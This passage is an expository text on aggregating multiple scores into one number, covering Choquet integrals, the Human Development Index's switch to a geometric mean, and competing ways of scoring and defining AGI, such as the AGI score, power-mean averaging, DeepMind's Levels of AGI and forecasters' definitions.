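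The most common shortcut allows interactions only between pairs. Grabisch and Labreuche (2010), in *A decade of application of the Choquet and Sugeno integrals*, consider this the best compromise between simplicity and flexibility, and *Robust sustainable development assessment with composite indices aggregating interacting dimensions* (2018) also finds it sufficient for most real applications. Ten abilities then need 55 numbers, ten for the abilities and 45 for the pairs. The result is a weighted sum with corrections:

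*C* = Σ *φ*ᵢ*x*ᵢ − ½ Σ *I*ᵢⱼ|*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ|

Here *φ*ᵢ is the Shapley value of ability *i* and *I*ᵢⱼ is the interaction between abilities *i* and *j*. The first sum is over abilities and the second is over pairs of abilities. A gap between two abilities lowers the result if they complement each other and raises it if they are redundant. For the three original students, the formula gives 13.8, 13.7 and 14.9, all within 0.1 of the exact results. The small errors come from an interaction among all three subjects.

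Even the full set of weights cannot represent every reasonable preference. Grabisch and Labreuche describe a school director who marks students from −10 to 10 in mathematics, statistics and language. If two students are good at mathematics, the director prefers the one who is better at language. If both are bad at mathematics, the director prefers the one who is better at statistics. Consider these two pairs:

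- With 4 in mathematics, the director prefers a student with 5 in statistics and −2 in language to one with 6 and −3.
- With −1 in mathematics, the director prefers the student with 6 and −3 to the one with 5 and −2.

All four students are best at statistics and worst at language. The Choquet integral is the same weighted sum for all students whose marks fall in the same order, so it applies the same exchange rates to both pairs and cannot reproduce both preferences.

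One remedy is to let the set weights change with the level of the marks. *As simple as possible but not simpler in Multiple Criteria Decision Aiding* (2019) models a dean who marks students out of 30. Below 25, the dean considers mathematics more important than physics and the two subjects redundant. Above 25, the dean considers physics more important and the two subjects complementary. This requires still more weights, so the dean has to supply more judgements or accept that many weightings fit the judgements already given.

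### How the Human Development Index changed its rule

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) has published the Human Development Index (HDI) since 1990. The index combines each country's health (measured by life expectancy), education and income. Each component is scaled from 0 at a fixed lower bound to 1 at an upper bound. The index uses the logarithm of income because an extra dollar matters less to a rich country.

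Until 2010 the Human Development Index (HDI) was the ordinary mean of its three components. That year UNDP switched to the geometric mean, changing the exponent from 1 to 0. Rodríguez, head of research at the office that produces the index, explained the reason in *What the New HDI tells us about Africa* (2010). Under the ordinary mean, the value of improving a component did not depend on how low it was, whereas under the geometric mean a country benefits more from improving a low component.

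Martin Ravallion, who directed the World Bank's research group, objected to the resulting trade-offs. The index implies a price for a year of life expectancy, which is the income a country could give up in exchange without changing its score. *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* (Ravallion, 2011) put this price at $0.51 per person in Zimbabwe and about $9,000 in the richest countries. The price in the richest country was over 17,000 times that in the poorest, although average income was 460 times as high. Switching to the geometric mean had lowered the price in all but eight of 169 countries.

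The Zimbabwean figure follows from the formula because income per person was $176, barely above the lower bound of $163, which made the income component only about 0.01. Life expectancy was about 47, or 27 years above the lower bound of 20, so one more year would have raised the health component by nearly 4 per cent. Under the geometric mean, a 4 per cent fall in the income component cancels this gain, and a loss of only about 50 cents in income produces that fall. Under an ordinary mean with the same bounds, the extra year would have been worth about a tenth of income in every country, or $18 in Zimbabwe.

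Rodríguez replied that the index measures capabilities, meaning what people are able to do and be, and not welfare, so its trade-offs do not represent the value of a life. In his view, the differences are large because income adds little to capabilities in rich countries. He also argued that the new formula barely changed the overall results, since sub-Saharan Africa's average was 62.3 per cent of the world's, compared with 64.1 per cent under the old one.

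Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, pointed out that UNDP had changed the formula because it disliked the old trade-offs, so it could not call trade-offs irrelevant. He also noted that the weight on longevity had fallen, especially in poor countries, so the diminishing value of income could not explain the whole change. The regional average is weak evidence that little changed, because it hides countries with very uneven profiles, such as Zimbabwe.

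Anand (2018), in *Recasting Human Development Measures*, makes a more basic objection. Under the geometric mean, an extra year of life adds less to the index in a country with low income or little schooling. Anand thinks it should count the same everywhere and recommends returning to the ordinary mean. A year of life is not less valuable to someone because their country is poor. The geometric mean makes more sense for abilities when one is of little use without another, as a surgeon's knowledge is without steady hands.

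The penalty for a low component can also make the index insensitive to progress in the other components. UNDP had defended the geometric mean on the grounds that changes in any component should not go unnoticed. Anand gives the example of a country with components of 0.5, 0.4 and 0. If the first rises to 0.8, the ordinary mean rises from 0.3 to 0.4, but the geometric mean stays at zero. He also cites Ravallion's (2012) calculation in *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* that Zimbabwe would have needed a life expectancy of 154 years to match the score of the next-lowest country, the Democratic Republic of Congo, through longevity alone.

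These extreme results depend partly on the lower bound for income, which UNDP had set at Zimbabwe's own income in 2008. With a lower bound of $100, the price of a year of life in Zimbabwe would have been about $3.70, seven times as high. The upper bounds don't affect the rankings under a geometric mean, because changing one multiplies every country's score by the same factor.

Ravallion agreed that the old index allowed too much compensation, and proposed an index by Satya Chakravarty instead. Chakravarty's index raises each component to a power between 0 and 1 and averages the results. This is a power mean without the final root, and omitting the root changes neither the rankings nor the trade-offs. With an exponent of 0.5, the implied value of an extra year of life in Zimbabwe would be about $3, compared with $18 under the ordinary mean and 50 cents under the geometric mean.

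*The 'Troubling Tradeoffs' Paradox and a Resolution* found that Chakravarty's indices have more sensible trade-offs than the HDI, but that the HDI produces more sensible rankings. UNDP still uses the geometric mean, according to Our World in Data's *Human Development Index* page, updated in 2025.

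## Averaging an AI system's cognitive profile

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known attempt to give AI systems something like an IQ. It defines *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) as an AI that can at least match a well-educated adult in both the range of its abilities and its skill at each one. It bases its list of abilities on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, which psychologists built over decades by studying which mental test scores rise and fall together. The model has general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning below it and many narrow abilities below those. Most major IQ tests now follow the model.

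The *AGI score* gives each of ten broad abilities up to 10 points, so it is an ordinary mean with equal weights. The table shows the points for OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
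| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

*Storage* means learning new information and keeping it. The tasks require recalling things a user mentioned in an earlier conversation, such as a grocery list or the ending of a draft novel. Neither model scored any points on these tasks. *Retrieval* means recalling what the model learned in training, quickly and without making things up.

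Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks and give examples instead of setting fixed questions. Graders judge whether a system can do the tasks, so two graders can reach different total scores. In August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues' website still listed only these two models, though AI companies have released much stronger ones since GPT-5.

### Full marks and partial scores

Hendrycks and colleagues reserve the term AGI for a score of 100 per cent. A system can reach 100 only by getting full marks on all ten abilities, so their definition of AGI is a conjunctive rule. Every power mean except the maximum would classify the same systems as AGI, because an average of ten scores reaches 100 only if all ten do. Below 100, the choice of rule determines how close to AGI a system appears to be.

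People would also find it hard to get full marks. The sample tasks include giving the shape of a sulfur tetrafluoride molecule, evaluating an infinite integral, describing the role of Iran's Guardian Council and saying which of two notes is higher. Many well-educated adults would miss at least one. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that 100 per cent represents someone who has mastered every area, not just someone with a degree. GPT-5's 57 per cent is therefore not a percentile, and it does not mean that GPT-5 has 57 per cent of a typical graduate's ability.

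They also warn that their total can mislead, and recommend publishing the whole profile with it. A system that scored zero for long-term memory storage and full marks on everything else would total 90 per cent, but would have a kind of amnesia that severely limited what it could do. They compare a mind to an engine held back by its weakest parts. Taken literally, this comparison would mean scoring a system by its weakest ability, which would give both GPT-4 and GPT-5 zero.

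In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) objects to the equal weights. A system that scores 90 per cent on speed earns 9 points towards AGI even if it cannot retain anything from one session to the next. Giving memory storage a larger weight would reduce the problem but not solve it. If storage counted for 30 per cent and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would score 44 per cent, and a system that was perfect at everything except storage would still score 70 per cent.

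The weights inside each ability also matter. Speech recognition is worth 4 points and planning is worth 1. GPT-5 gets as many points for transcribing speech as for all of its working memory. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights could be reasonable. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) attributes this freedom to using a theory of human intelligence for a new purpose. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll model specifies which abilities to test, but whoever applies it to AI still has to choose the weights, the aggregation rule and the conditions of the memory tests.

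An AI system's strengths can make up for its weaknesses in practice as well as in its total score. GPT-5 can take in a very long text at once, so a programmer can give it an entire codebase at the start of each session instead of relying on it to remember the code. Hendrycks and colleagues regard this as a workaround that hides a missing ability. It is expensive, and it fails on tasks that build up days or weeks of context. Searching the internet makes up for unreliable recall of facts, but it cannot replace a memory of the user's past conversations. These examples suggest that strengths compensate for weak memory on short tasks but much less on long ones, while a plain sum gives them the same credit in both cases.

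### Averaging over degrees of compensation

Fourati argues that adding up points across abilities lets a system look general while it lacks an essential one. He also rejects using the minimum score, because it doesn't rise until the weakest ability improves. He instead averages the power means for every exponent from −1 (the harmonic mean) to 1 (the ordinary mean), rather than choosing one exponent.

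| Exponent | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 58% |
| 0.5 | 16% | 50% |
| 0 | 0% | 16% |
| −0.5 | 0% | 0% |
| −1 | 0% | 0% |
| Average from −1 to 1 | 7% | 24% |

His plain mean for GPT-5 is one point higher than the published 57. Adding a point to any one ability on which GPT-5 scored 4 reproduces all his figures, and the calculations below also add that point.

Fourati draws part of his case from human psychology. He takes the correlations between people's abilities as a sign that the abilities depend on one another, so an average can overstate competence. But the same correlations are the main defence of the total IQ score. His better evidence is that a limited working memory can hold back a person's reasoning, which is a reason to expect one weakness to impair other abilities.

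Fourati also compares his scores with results on difficult benchmarks. His 24 per cent for GPT-5 is closer than the plain mean of 58 per cent to the 10 to 18 per cent that versions of the model scored on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual reasoning puzzles. His 7 per cent for GPT-4 is close to the 6 per cent it scored on BIG-Bench Extra Hard. This is weak support, because the percentages measure different things and a different benchmark could favour the plain mean. For example, in his own data, the slightly later GPT-5.1 scored 88 per cent on a set of graduate-level science questions.

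### How much depends on one zero

Fourati replaces every zero with a *floor* of 10⁻⁶, one millionth of full marks, because a single zero would otherwise make the average zero at exponents of 0 and below. This floor largely determines the geometric mean, although he considers it too small to affect the scores. It does not change the scores for the other nine abilities.

| Floor | Geometric mean | Average from −1 to 1 |
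|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 39% | 36% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 16% | 24% |
| 10⁻⁹ | 8% | 23% |

The geometric mean of ten scores is a tenth root, so if one score is at the floor, the mean falls by about a fifth each time the floor is made ten times smaller. The tests provide no basis for choosing a floor of one millionth over one billionth. Fourati suggests treating the floor as the lowest ability a test can detect, but Hendrycks and colleagues award whole points, so the smallest score above zero is a tenth of full marks. A system that could do 1 per cent of the storage tasks might well appear in their table as zero.

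Fourati's averaged score for GPT-5 is steadier. Once the floor is very small, making it smaller hardly changes the score, which never falls below about 22 per cent. This is because exponents below zero contribute almost nothing, so averaging from −1 to 1 gives roughly half the average from 0 to 1. The range of exponents matters more than the floor. The score is 46 per cent when averaged from 0 to 1, 24 per cent from −1 to 1, and 16 per cent from −2 to 1. Fourati chose −1 as the lower limit because lower exponents react too little to progress, which is sensible but does not explain why the limit should be exactly −1.

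The averaged score is also very sensitive to the first point for memory storage. If a grader gave GPT-5 a single point for storage, its plain mean would rise from 58 to 59 per cent and its averaged score from 24 to 49. Fourati simulates a future model that scores 30 per cent on storage but otherwise matches GPT-5, and he takes the large gain as evidence that closing one gap greatly improves a system. By the same arithmetic, that model's averaged score would be about 55 per cent, with most of the gain coming from the first point. Having some memory instead of none may well be a big improvement, but the formula would produce the same jump for any ability that started at zero, including an unimportant one.

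The division of abilities matters for the same reason. Earlier versions of the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model treated long-term storage and retrieval as one ability. If an evaluator merged the two again and gave GPT-5 the average of their scores, about 20 per cent, none of its abilities would score zero. The averaged score would be 55 per cent instead of 24, although GPT-5's memory would be no better. The plain mean would rise only from 58 to 62.

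Fourati considers even 24 per cent an upper bound, because Hendrycks and colleagues also add up points within each ability. When he uses weighted geometric means there as well, GPT-5's reasoning score falls from 70 to 19 per cent and its auditory processing score from 60 to about 1. GPT-5 transcribes speech well, but its auditory score falls this far because it got zero for rhythm, musical judgement and distinguishing the sounds within words. Rhythm does not matter to someone who needs a transcript. A severe penalty is much easier to justify for long-term memory, which many kinds of work require, but a single exponent cannot treat the two gaps differently.

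Fourati's averaged score is much closer to the plain mean when no individual score is zero. He also applied his method to 17 benchmarks, on which Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored from 23 to 95 per cent. The model's averaged score was 67 per cent, compared with a plain mean of 72 per cent. None of the benchmarks tested whether a model remembers earlier sessions, and Fourati warns that no percentage measures progress towards AGI unless the tests cover every essential ability.

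Compromise programming can penalise weak abilities without setting a minimum score for each. With an ideal of 100 on every ability, an exponent of 2 and the published points, GPT-5's average shortfall is 53, so it scores 47 per cent, while GPT-4 scores 22 per cent. GPT-5's zero for storage lowers its score considerably but does not determine it. The exponent of 2 is still a choice, and Fourati recommends reporting the plain mean alongside any stricter measure because no single number can capture general intelligence.

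### DeepMind's profile without a total

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind propose a framework that gives no overall score. It lists eight basic faculties: perception, generation of outputs such as speech and actions, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing what one knows) and executive functions such as planning. It adds two that combine the others, problem solving and social cognition. The framework leaves out speed because speed depends partly on hardware and network connections. If Hendrycks and colleagues had also left out speed, GPT-5's published total would have been 60 per cent.

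In their evaluation, researchers first test the AI system on many tasks for each faculty. The questions are private, so the system cannot have seen them in training, and an independent party checks the tasks and results. The researchers then give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. Finally, they work out what percentage of those people the system outperforms on each faculty. The result is a profile of ten percentiles, which provides the human comparison that the AGI score lacks.

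Burnell and colleagues do not combine the percentiles, but they base their interpretation on the lowest ones. A system below the human median on any faculty is likely to struggle with some real tasks. A system above the median on all ten should do well in many situations, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample.

These are conjunctive rules that few people would meet. If scores on the ten faculties correlate at 0.5, only one person in eleven is above the median on all ten. A system that passes this test therefore has a much more even profile than most people.

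The framework also hides some of the aggregation inside individual scores. To produce one percentile for memory, researchers have to combine tests of factual knowledge, memory for events, memory for skills, remembering to do things later and useful forgetting. A system that knew many facts but forgot every conversation could get a respectable percentile for memory, depending on how researchers combined the tests. Burnell and colleagues leave this choice open. They suggest either adding up the results or fitting a statistical model, and they want researchers to report the uncertainty in each estimate.

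Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues treat a search tool as a way of hiding weak memory. Burnell and colleagues recognise that a system that can look up historical events is not showing that it remembers them. At a minimum, they want the people in the comparison group to have the same tools.

The framework's published profiles are hypothetical, and it has no results for real systems yet. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) identified learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition as the faculties with the largest gaps in existing tests. They announced a contest with $200,000 in prizes for new tests of these five.

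### A number for unevenness

Another DeepMind group, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), offers a single number for how uneven a model's profile is, rather than how good. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, they convert each of a model's scores to the number of standard deviations above or below the human average, capped at 3 in either direction so that one extreme result does not dominate the index. The *jaggedness index* is the standard deviation of these converted scores. A model with the same strengths and weaknesses as people gets an index of zero.

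They illustrate the method with two of Google's models and two tests, a mathematics contest (AIME 2025) and a set of visual puzzles (ARC-AGI-1).

| Model | Mathematics | Visual puzzles | Average | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

Gemini 3 Pro is better than Gemini 2.5 Pro on both tests and also less jagged, because it improved more on the puzzles, where Gemini 2.5 Pro was weak. But the jaggedness index can also fall when a model gets worse. If Gemini 2.5 Pro's mathematics had dropped to the level of its puzzle-solving, its index would have fallen to zero.

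The index also depends on the comparison group. Morris and colleagues compared mathematics scores with those of experts and puzzle scores with those of people in general. AIME contestants are far better at mathematics than most adults, so comparing Gemini 2.5 Pro with ordinary adults would probably put it at the cap of 3, which would raise its index from 1.5 to about 2. Because the example uses only two tests, it demonstrates the calculation but does not measure either model's overall jaggedness.

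Morris and colleagues judge a system's progress towards AGI by the level of its weakest general ability, not by the index, which they use to show how unevenly its other abilities rise above that level. On this view, two systems held back by equally weak memory would be at the same stage, even if one was far better at everything else.

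## Human percentiles and "most tasks" in definitions of AGI

Many definitions of AGI compare a system with people one task at a time and require it to do well enough on most tasks. Such a definition needs a *percentile cutoff*, the share of people the system must match or beat on a task, and a *share cutoff*, the proportion of tasks on which it must do so. Together they make a counting rule, like the one that classed a tumour as malignant if at least two of seven cell characteristics looked suspicious. Hendrycks and colleagues instead average over abilities, so a high score on one ability can make up for a low score on another.

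### Two cutoffs for measuring poverty

Economists developed the general form of these rules to measure poverty. A person can lack schooling, health care and income in any combination, so measuring poverty requires a rule for which combinations count as poor. *Counting and Multidimensional Poverty Measurement* (Alkire and Foster, 2009) defines a person as deprived in dimension *j* if their level *y*ⱼ is below that dimension's cutoff *z*ⱼ, and as poor if they are deprived in at least *k* dimensions.

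If *k* = 1, one deprivation makes a person poor. With many dimensions, this rule counts most of the population as poor, including people hardly anyone would call poor. If *k* equals the number of dimensions, a person deprived in everything except health is not counted as poor. Earlier researchers chose cutoffs in between. Mack and Lansley in 1985 counted people as poor if they had at least 3 of 26 deprivations, and a 2003 UNICEF report counted children with two or more deprivations as living in extreme poverty.

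Replacing "deprived in a dimension" with "below the human cutoff on a task" turns the poverty-counting rule into a definition of AGI. A system then qualifies if it falls short on fewer than *k* tasks. With ten tasks and *k* = 3, it has to reach the cutoff on at least eight. Setting *k* = 1 requires it to reach the cutoff on every task. Most people would not count as generally intelligent by that standard, just as most people count as poor when the poverty measure uses *k* = 1.

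Like the conjunctive rule, the Alkire-Foster method requires only that levels within each dimension can be ranked, and income above the cutoff does not make up for missing schooling. The method also allows weights, so some dimensions can count for more than others.

Permanyer and Riffe, in *Multidimensional poverty measurement*, object that simple counting cannot capture interactions between dimensions. For example, an AI system that often forgets instructions may be manageable if it asks when it is unsure, but dangerous if it never asks. A count treats these two shortfalls like any other pair.

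### The Levels of AGI

The best-known counting definition comes from Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024), which grades systems by how well they perform and, separately, by whether they are narrow or general.

| Level | Performance on a task |
|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
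| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile |
| Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile |
| Superhuman | Better than all humans |

A system can be superhuman but narrow, like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. To be a general AI at a given level, it has to reach that level on a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues rated the chatbots of the time as Emerging AGI because those systems were Competent at short essays and simple code but not at most other tasks.

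Morris and colleagues set exact percentile cutoffs but don't specify an exact share of tasks. A Competent AGI must perform "at least at the 50th percentile for skilled adult humans on most cognitive tasks". They later write that testers can assume a system has the relevant generality if it passes "the majority of the envisioned AGI benchmark". They then "hesitate to specify the number or percentage of tasks" but expect "a very high percentage" that "will probably not be 100%". They also write that one can show a system is not an AGI at a given level just by identifying "tasks that people can typically do but the system cannot adequately perform". Taken literally, that would let a few failures, or even one, disqualify a system that passes the majority.

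A system's level can change by two depending on whether "most tasks" means a majority or a very high percentage. Suppose a system's percentiles among skilled adults on ten tasks are 99, 99, 99, 95, 92, 90, 85, 60, 40 and 10. It reaches at least the 90th percentile on six of the tasks, which is a majority, but the highest percentile it reaches on nine of them is the 40th.

| Tasks that must reach the level | Percentile reached on that many | Level |
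|---|---|---|
| 6 of 10 | 90 | Expert |
| 8 of 10 | 60 | Competent |
| 9 of 10 | 40 | Emerging |

Morris and colleagues call the right share of tasks an open research question. They defend not requiring every task, because people are generally intelligent without being consistent across all tasks.

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". "Most" is naturally read as a share of the value, but it could also mean a share of the kinds of work. Suppose an economy has 100 kinds of work, and 20 of them account for 70 per cent of the value, measured by wages. A system that outperforms people only at those 20 would meet the definition if "most" refers to value, while one that outperforms them only at the other 80 would meet it if "most" refers to kinds. Specifying weights for the tasks, as in Alkire and Foster's method, would make clear which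 is meant.

The charter also gives no percentile. Morris and colleagues match its definition to their Exceptional level, but consider Competent AGI the best fit for several other well-known definitions.

### How many people would qualify

Applying a counting rule to people is one way to judge how strict it is. Suppose ten abilities are normally distributed, every pair correlates at 0.5, and the percentile cutoff is the median.

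One way to model each person's scores is to draw eleven independent numbers from the same bell curve, one for each of the ten abilities and one extra. The score on each ability is that ability's number minus the extra one. Any two scores share the extra number, so they correlate at 0.5. The median score is zero, so a score is above the median when the ability's number is larger than the extra one. The extra number is equally likely to hold any rank among the eleven, so every count of above-median abilities, from none to ten, has a probability of 1/11.

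| Abilities above the median | Correlation 0.5 | Independent |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | 1 in 11 (9%) | 1 in 1,024 (0.1%) |
| At least eight | 3 in 11 (27%) | 56 in 1,024 (5%) |
| At least six | 5 in 11 (45%) | 386 in 1,024 (38%) |

A share cutoff of six in ten is therefore quite lenient for people, whether or not their abilities are correlated. Correlation matters much more near the top of the table, where it changes the number of people who qualify by a factor of about 90.

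For a long list of tasks, the same model gives the share of people who would clear each of the three percentile cutoffs.

| Percentile cutoff | On at least half of the tasks | On at least 90% of the tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 50th | 1 in 2 | 1 in 10 |
| 90th | 1 in 29 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 99th | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 410,000 |

Raising the required share of tasks from half to 90 per cent makes the Competent level five times as rare and the Exceptional level about 200 times as rare. The meaning of "most" therefore matters much more at the higher levels. The figures for the 99th percentile depend heavily on the tails of the bell curve, so they are reliable only as orders of magnitude.

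### Which adults set the standard

These calculations compare each person with the whole population. Morris and colleagues compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill, so they would judge its English writing against that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. Nearly all adults in an English-speaking country can write, so the median writer is close to the median adult. But if 5 per cent of adults can program, the median programmer is better than 97.5 per cent of all adults, so a "50th percentile" cutoff for programming requires specialist skill.

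If all ten abilities were specialist skills of this kind, about one person in 14,000 would reach the cutoff on every one, instead of one in 11. Even this is an overestimate, because the model ignores the years it takes to learn each skill. No lawyer is also a median surgeon, translator and structural engineer. "Competent AGI" describes the combined skills of a whole staff of capable people, though the name suggests just one.

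"Skilled" also needs a boundary. The median programming score is much higher among people who program for a living than among everyone who has finished an introductory course, so the same system could be rated Expert against the broader group and Emerging against the professionals. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* notes that the DeepMind proposal includes no method for setting the human benchmarks. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* makes the same complaint about "most tasks" definitions in general, since people can disagree about which tasks and which humans to use.

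An AI system's percentile also depends on the tools available to the people it is compared with and on the skill of its own users. Morris and colleagues leave open whether the people in the comparison may use tools, including AI tools. They suggest that the answer depends on the task, since comparing a self-driving car with a driver who has no modern safety aids would be uninformative. They also estimate that the image generator DALL-E 2 was Expert in theory but perhaps only Competent in practice, because most users could not write prompts that produced its best results.

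### Listing and splitting the tasks

The share of tasks a system passes depends on how the testers divide up the work, so it can change even when the system's ability doesn't. Suppose a system passes eight tasks out of ten, or 80 per cent. If the testers split each of the eight into three smaller tasks, and the system passes all of those, it passes 24 of 26, or 92 per cent. If they instead split each of the two failed tasks into three, and the system fails all of those, it passes 8 of 14, or 57 per cent.

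There is no natural list of tasks against which to measure "most tasks." Morris and colleagues consider it impossible to list everything a general intelligence could do, so they propose a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding tasks. This protects against systems trained on the test, but it makes the share of tasks a system passes depend on which tasks testers add. If they add tasks because current systems fail them, the share can fall even while the systems improve.

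Testing only a sample of tasks adds a little more uncertainty. If the rule requires 90 per cent and the testers draw 50 tasks at random from everything people do, a system that can do 88 per cent of all tasks will pass 44 per cent of the time, and one that can do 92 per cent will fail 21 per cent of the time.

Weighting the tasks by hours worked or wages paid would remove the effect of splitting a task, because its parts would have the same total weight as the whole. But this only works for paid work, and Morris and colleagues also want to include creativity and social skills that may have no clear economic value. They also ask whether some tasks, such as learning new skills, should be compulsory at certain levels, which would add a veto to the counting rule. According to *The Alkire-Foster Counting Methodology*, designing any poverty measure involves value judgements, and the same is true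 of defining AGI in this way.

### What a percentile leaves out

A percentile shows where a system ranks among people but not how far its performance is from theirs. Suppose human transcribers make 5 errors per 1,000 words on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5. A system that makes 6 errors is at about the 2nd percentile, although few readers would notice the difference. A system that makes 60 errors is at the 0th percentile and is much less useful. Under a counting rule with a cutoff at the median, both systems fail the task, and the failures count equally.

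Alkire and Foster address this in poverty measurement by recording each shortfall, where the data allow it, as a fraction of the cutoff, (*z*ⱼ − *y*ⱼ)/*z*ⱼ, and raising it to a power. An exponent of 0 counts the shortfalls, 1 adds up their sizes, and 2 gives extra weight to the large ones. With a cutoff of 60, a score of 59 has a shortfall of 0.02 and P's memory score of 20 has one of 0.67. But this requires scores on a scale with equal steps and a meaningful zero, and testers often use percentiles because they lack such a scale.

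Percentiles are also hard to measure near the top. A system at the true 99th percentile has a 37 per cent chance of beating everyone in a random sample of 100 people, so a sample of that size isn't enough to distinguish an Exceptional system from a Superhuman one. Separating the levels properly would take thousands of skilled people for each task in a benchmark that may have hundreds.

### Definitions that require every task

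Some definitions replace "most" with "every". They then don't have to specify a share of tasks, but how strict they are still depends on which tasks are listed and the cutoff for each one.

ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI puzzle tests created by François Chollet, defines AGI without a fixed list of tasks. It holds that AGI has arrived once people can no longer devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. One such task is enough to show that a system is not AGI. The evidence that a system is AGI is a failed search for such tasks, which is more convincing the harder people have looked. Forecasters on the website Metaculus expect the best score on ARC-AGI-2 to reach about 96 per cent before 2027, but a near-perfect score on one set of puzzles does not meet the criterion if the designers can come up with another set that is easy for people and hard for AI.

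ARC Prize's criterion has a share cutoff of 100 per cent but a low percentile cutoff, because it counts only easy tasks. A system that could do everything an ordinary adult finds easy, but no professional work, would meet it and fall short of Competent AGI. A system that beat the median professional on 95 per cent of tasks might be Competent AGI, but it would fail ARC Prize's criterion if it could not solve a simple visual puzzle.

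The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a stricter definition for its surveys. A commercially available system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. It must cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The comparison is with professionals' performance in 2025, so the standard won't rise as people get better with AI tools.

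"Every" thus applies to occupations, and a counting rule applies to the tasks within each one. The requirement to clear every occupation is strict. If there were 500 occupations, and a system had an independent 99.9 per cent chance of clearing each, it would have only a 61 per cent chance of clearing them all.

"The 90th-percentile professional" could also mean either someone at the 90th percentile on each task or someone at the 90th percentile overall. Somebody at the 90th percentile overall usually ranks lower on any single task, at about the 82nd percentile if the tasks correlate at 0.5 and there are many of them. A footnote in the same publication describes the standard differently, as beating top human performance on the "vast majority" of non-physical work tasks.

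Metaculus resolves its AGI questions with short lists of tests, and a single system has to pass all of them. An older version of the list for its easier question appears in Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*:

- pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell the system from a person by talking to both
- score at least 90 per cent on Winograd schemas, which test whether a reader can work out what a pronoun refers to
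- reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college admission test, working from images of the pages
- learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms within the equivalent of 100 hours of play

The question describes all four as easy for a typical college-educated person, although three-quarters of the students who take the SAT score below its 75th percentile.

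The harder question has more demanding requirements, which a user's summary in the online discussion *In what year will we have AGI* lists as a long adversarial Turing test, assembling a model car from the instructions, a coding test, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. On MMLU, the system needs an average of 90 per cent and at least 75 per cent on every subject. A system that scores 100 on 56 subjects and 74 on the other fails, despite an average of 99.5. The Japanese bar examination uses the same kind of mixed rule.

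### Why the dates differ

The definitions come with very different dates.

| Definition | Median date | Middle half of the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | September 2027 | September 2026 to November 2029 |
| Metaculus, general AI | November 2030 | March 2028 to October 2036 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | 2050 | 2039 to 2065 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | 2047 | not reported |

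Superforecasters are people with unusually good records in forecasting competitions. The institute's dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and the median expert gives that an 80 per cent chance. Including the 20 per cent chance that it doesn't would move the experts' median date to about 2057. The Metaculus dates come from its question list in 2026, and the institute's survey ran from 20 April to 11 May that year.

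At the other extreme, the consultancy Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* (2026) says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra already meets its definition. That definition is much less demanding, since Forrester concedes that today's models are unreliable and cannot build up shared context as a colleague would. Its "competent AGI" shares a name with the Competent AGI of Morris and colleagues but has little else in common with it.

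Changing "most" to "every" in a definition of AGI could in principle delay the date when AI meets it by many years. Suppose the years in which AI systems master different tasks follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of five years. If they master half the tasks by 2030, they reach 90 per cent in the middle of 2036 and master the last of 1,000 tasks in about 2046. The change in wording could therefore delay the date by about 16 years, or 32 years if the standard deviation were ten.

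But Metaculus's two questions and the institute's survey all use "every", and their dates still range from 2027 to 2050. Passing four tests is far easier than meeting a standard in hundreds of occupations. Metaculus's harder list also includes a robotics task, which the institute's definition excludes, and the institute adds a limit on cost and requires a commercial product. The institute also asks when more than half of its panel will agree that AGI exists, so its date has to allow for the time it takes to persuade them.

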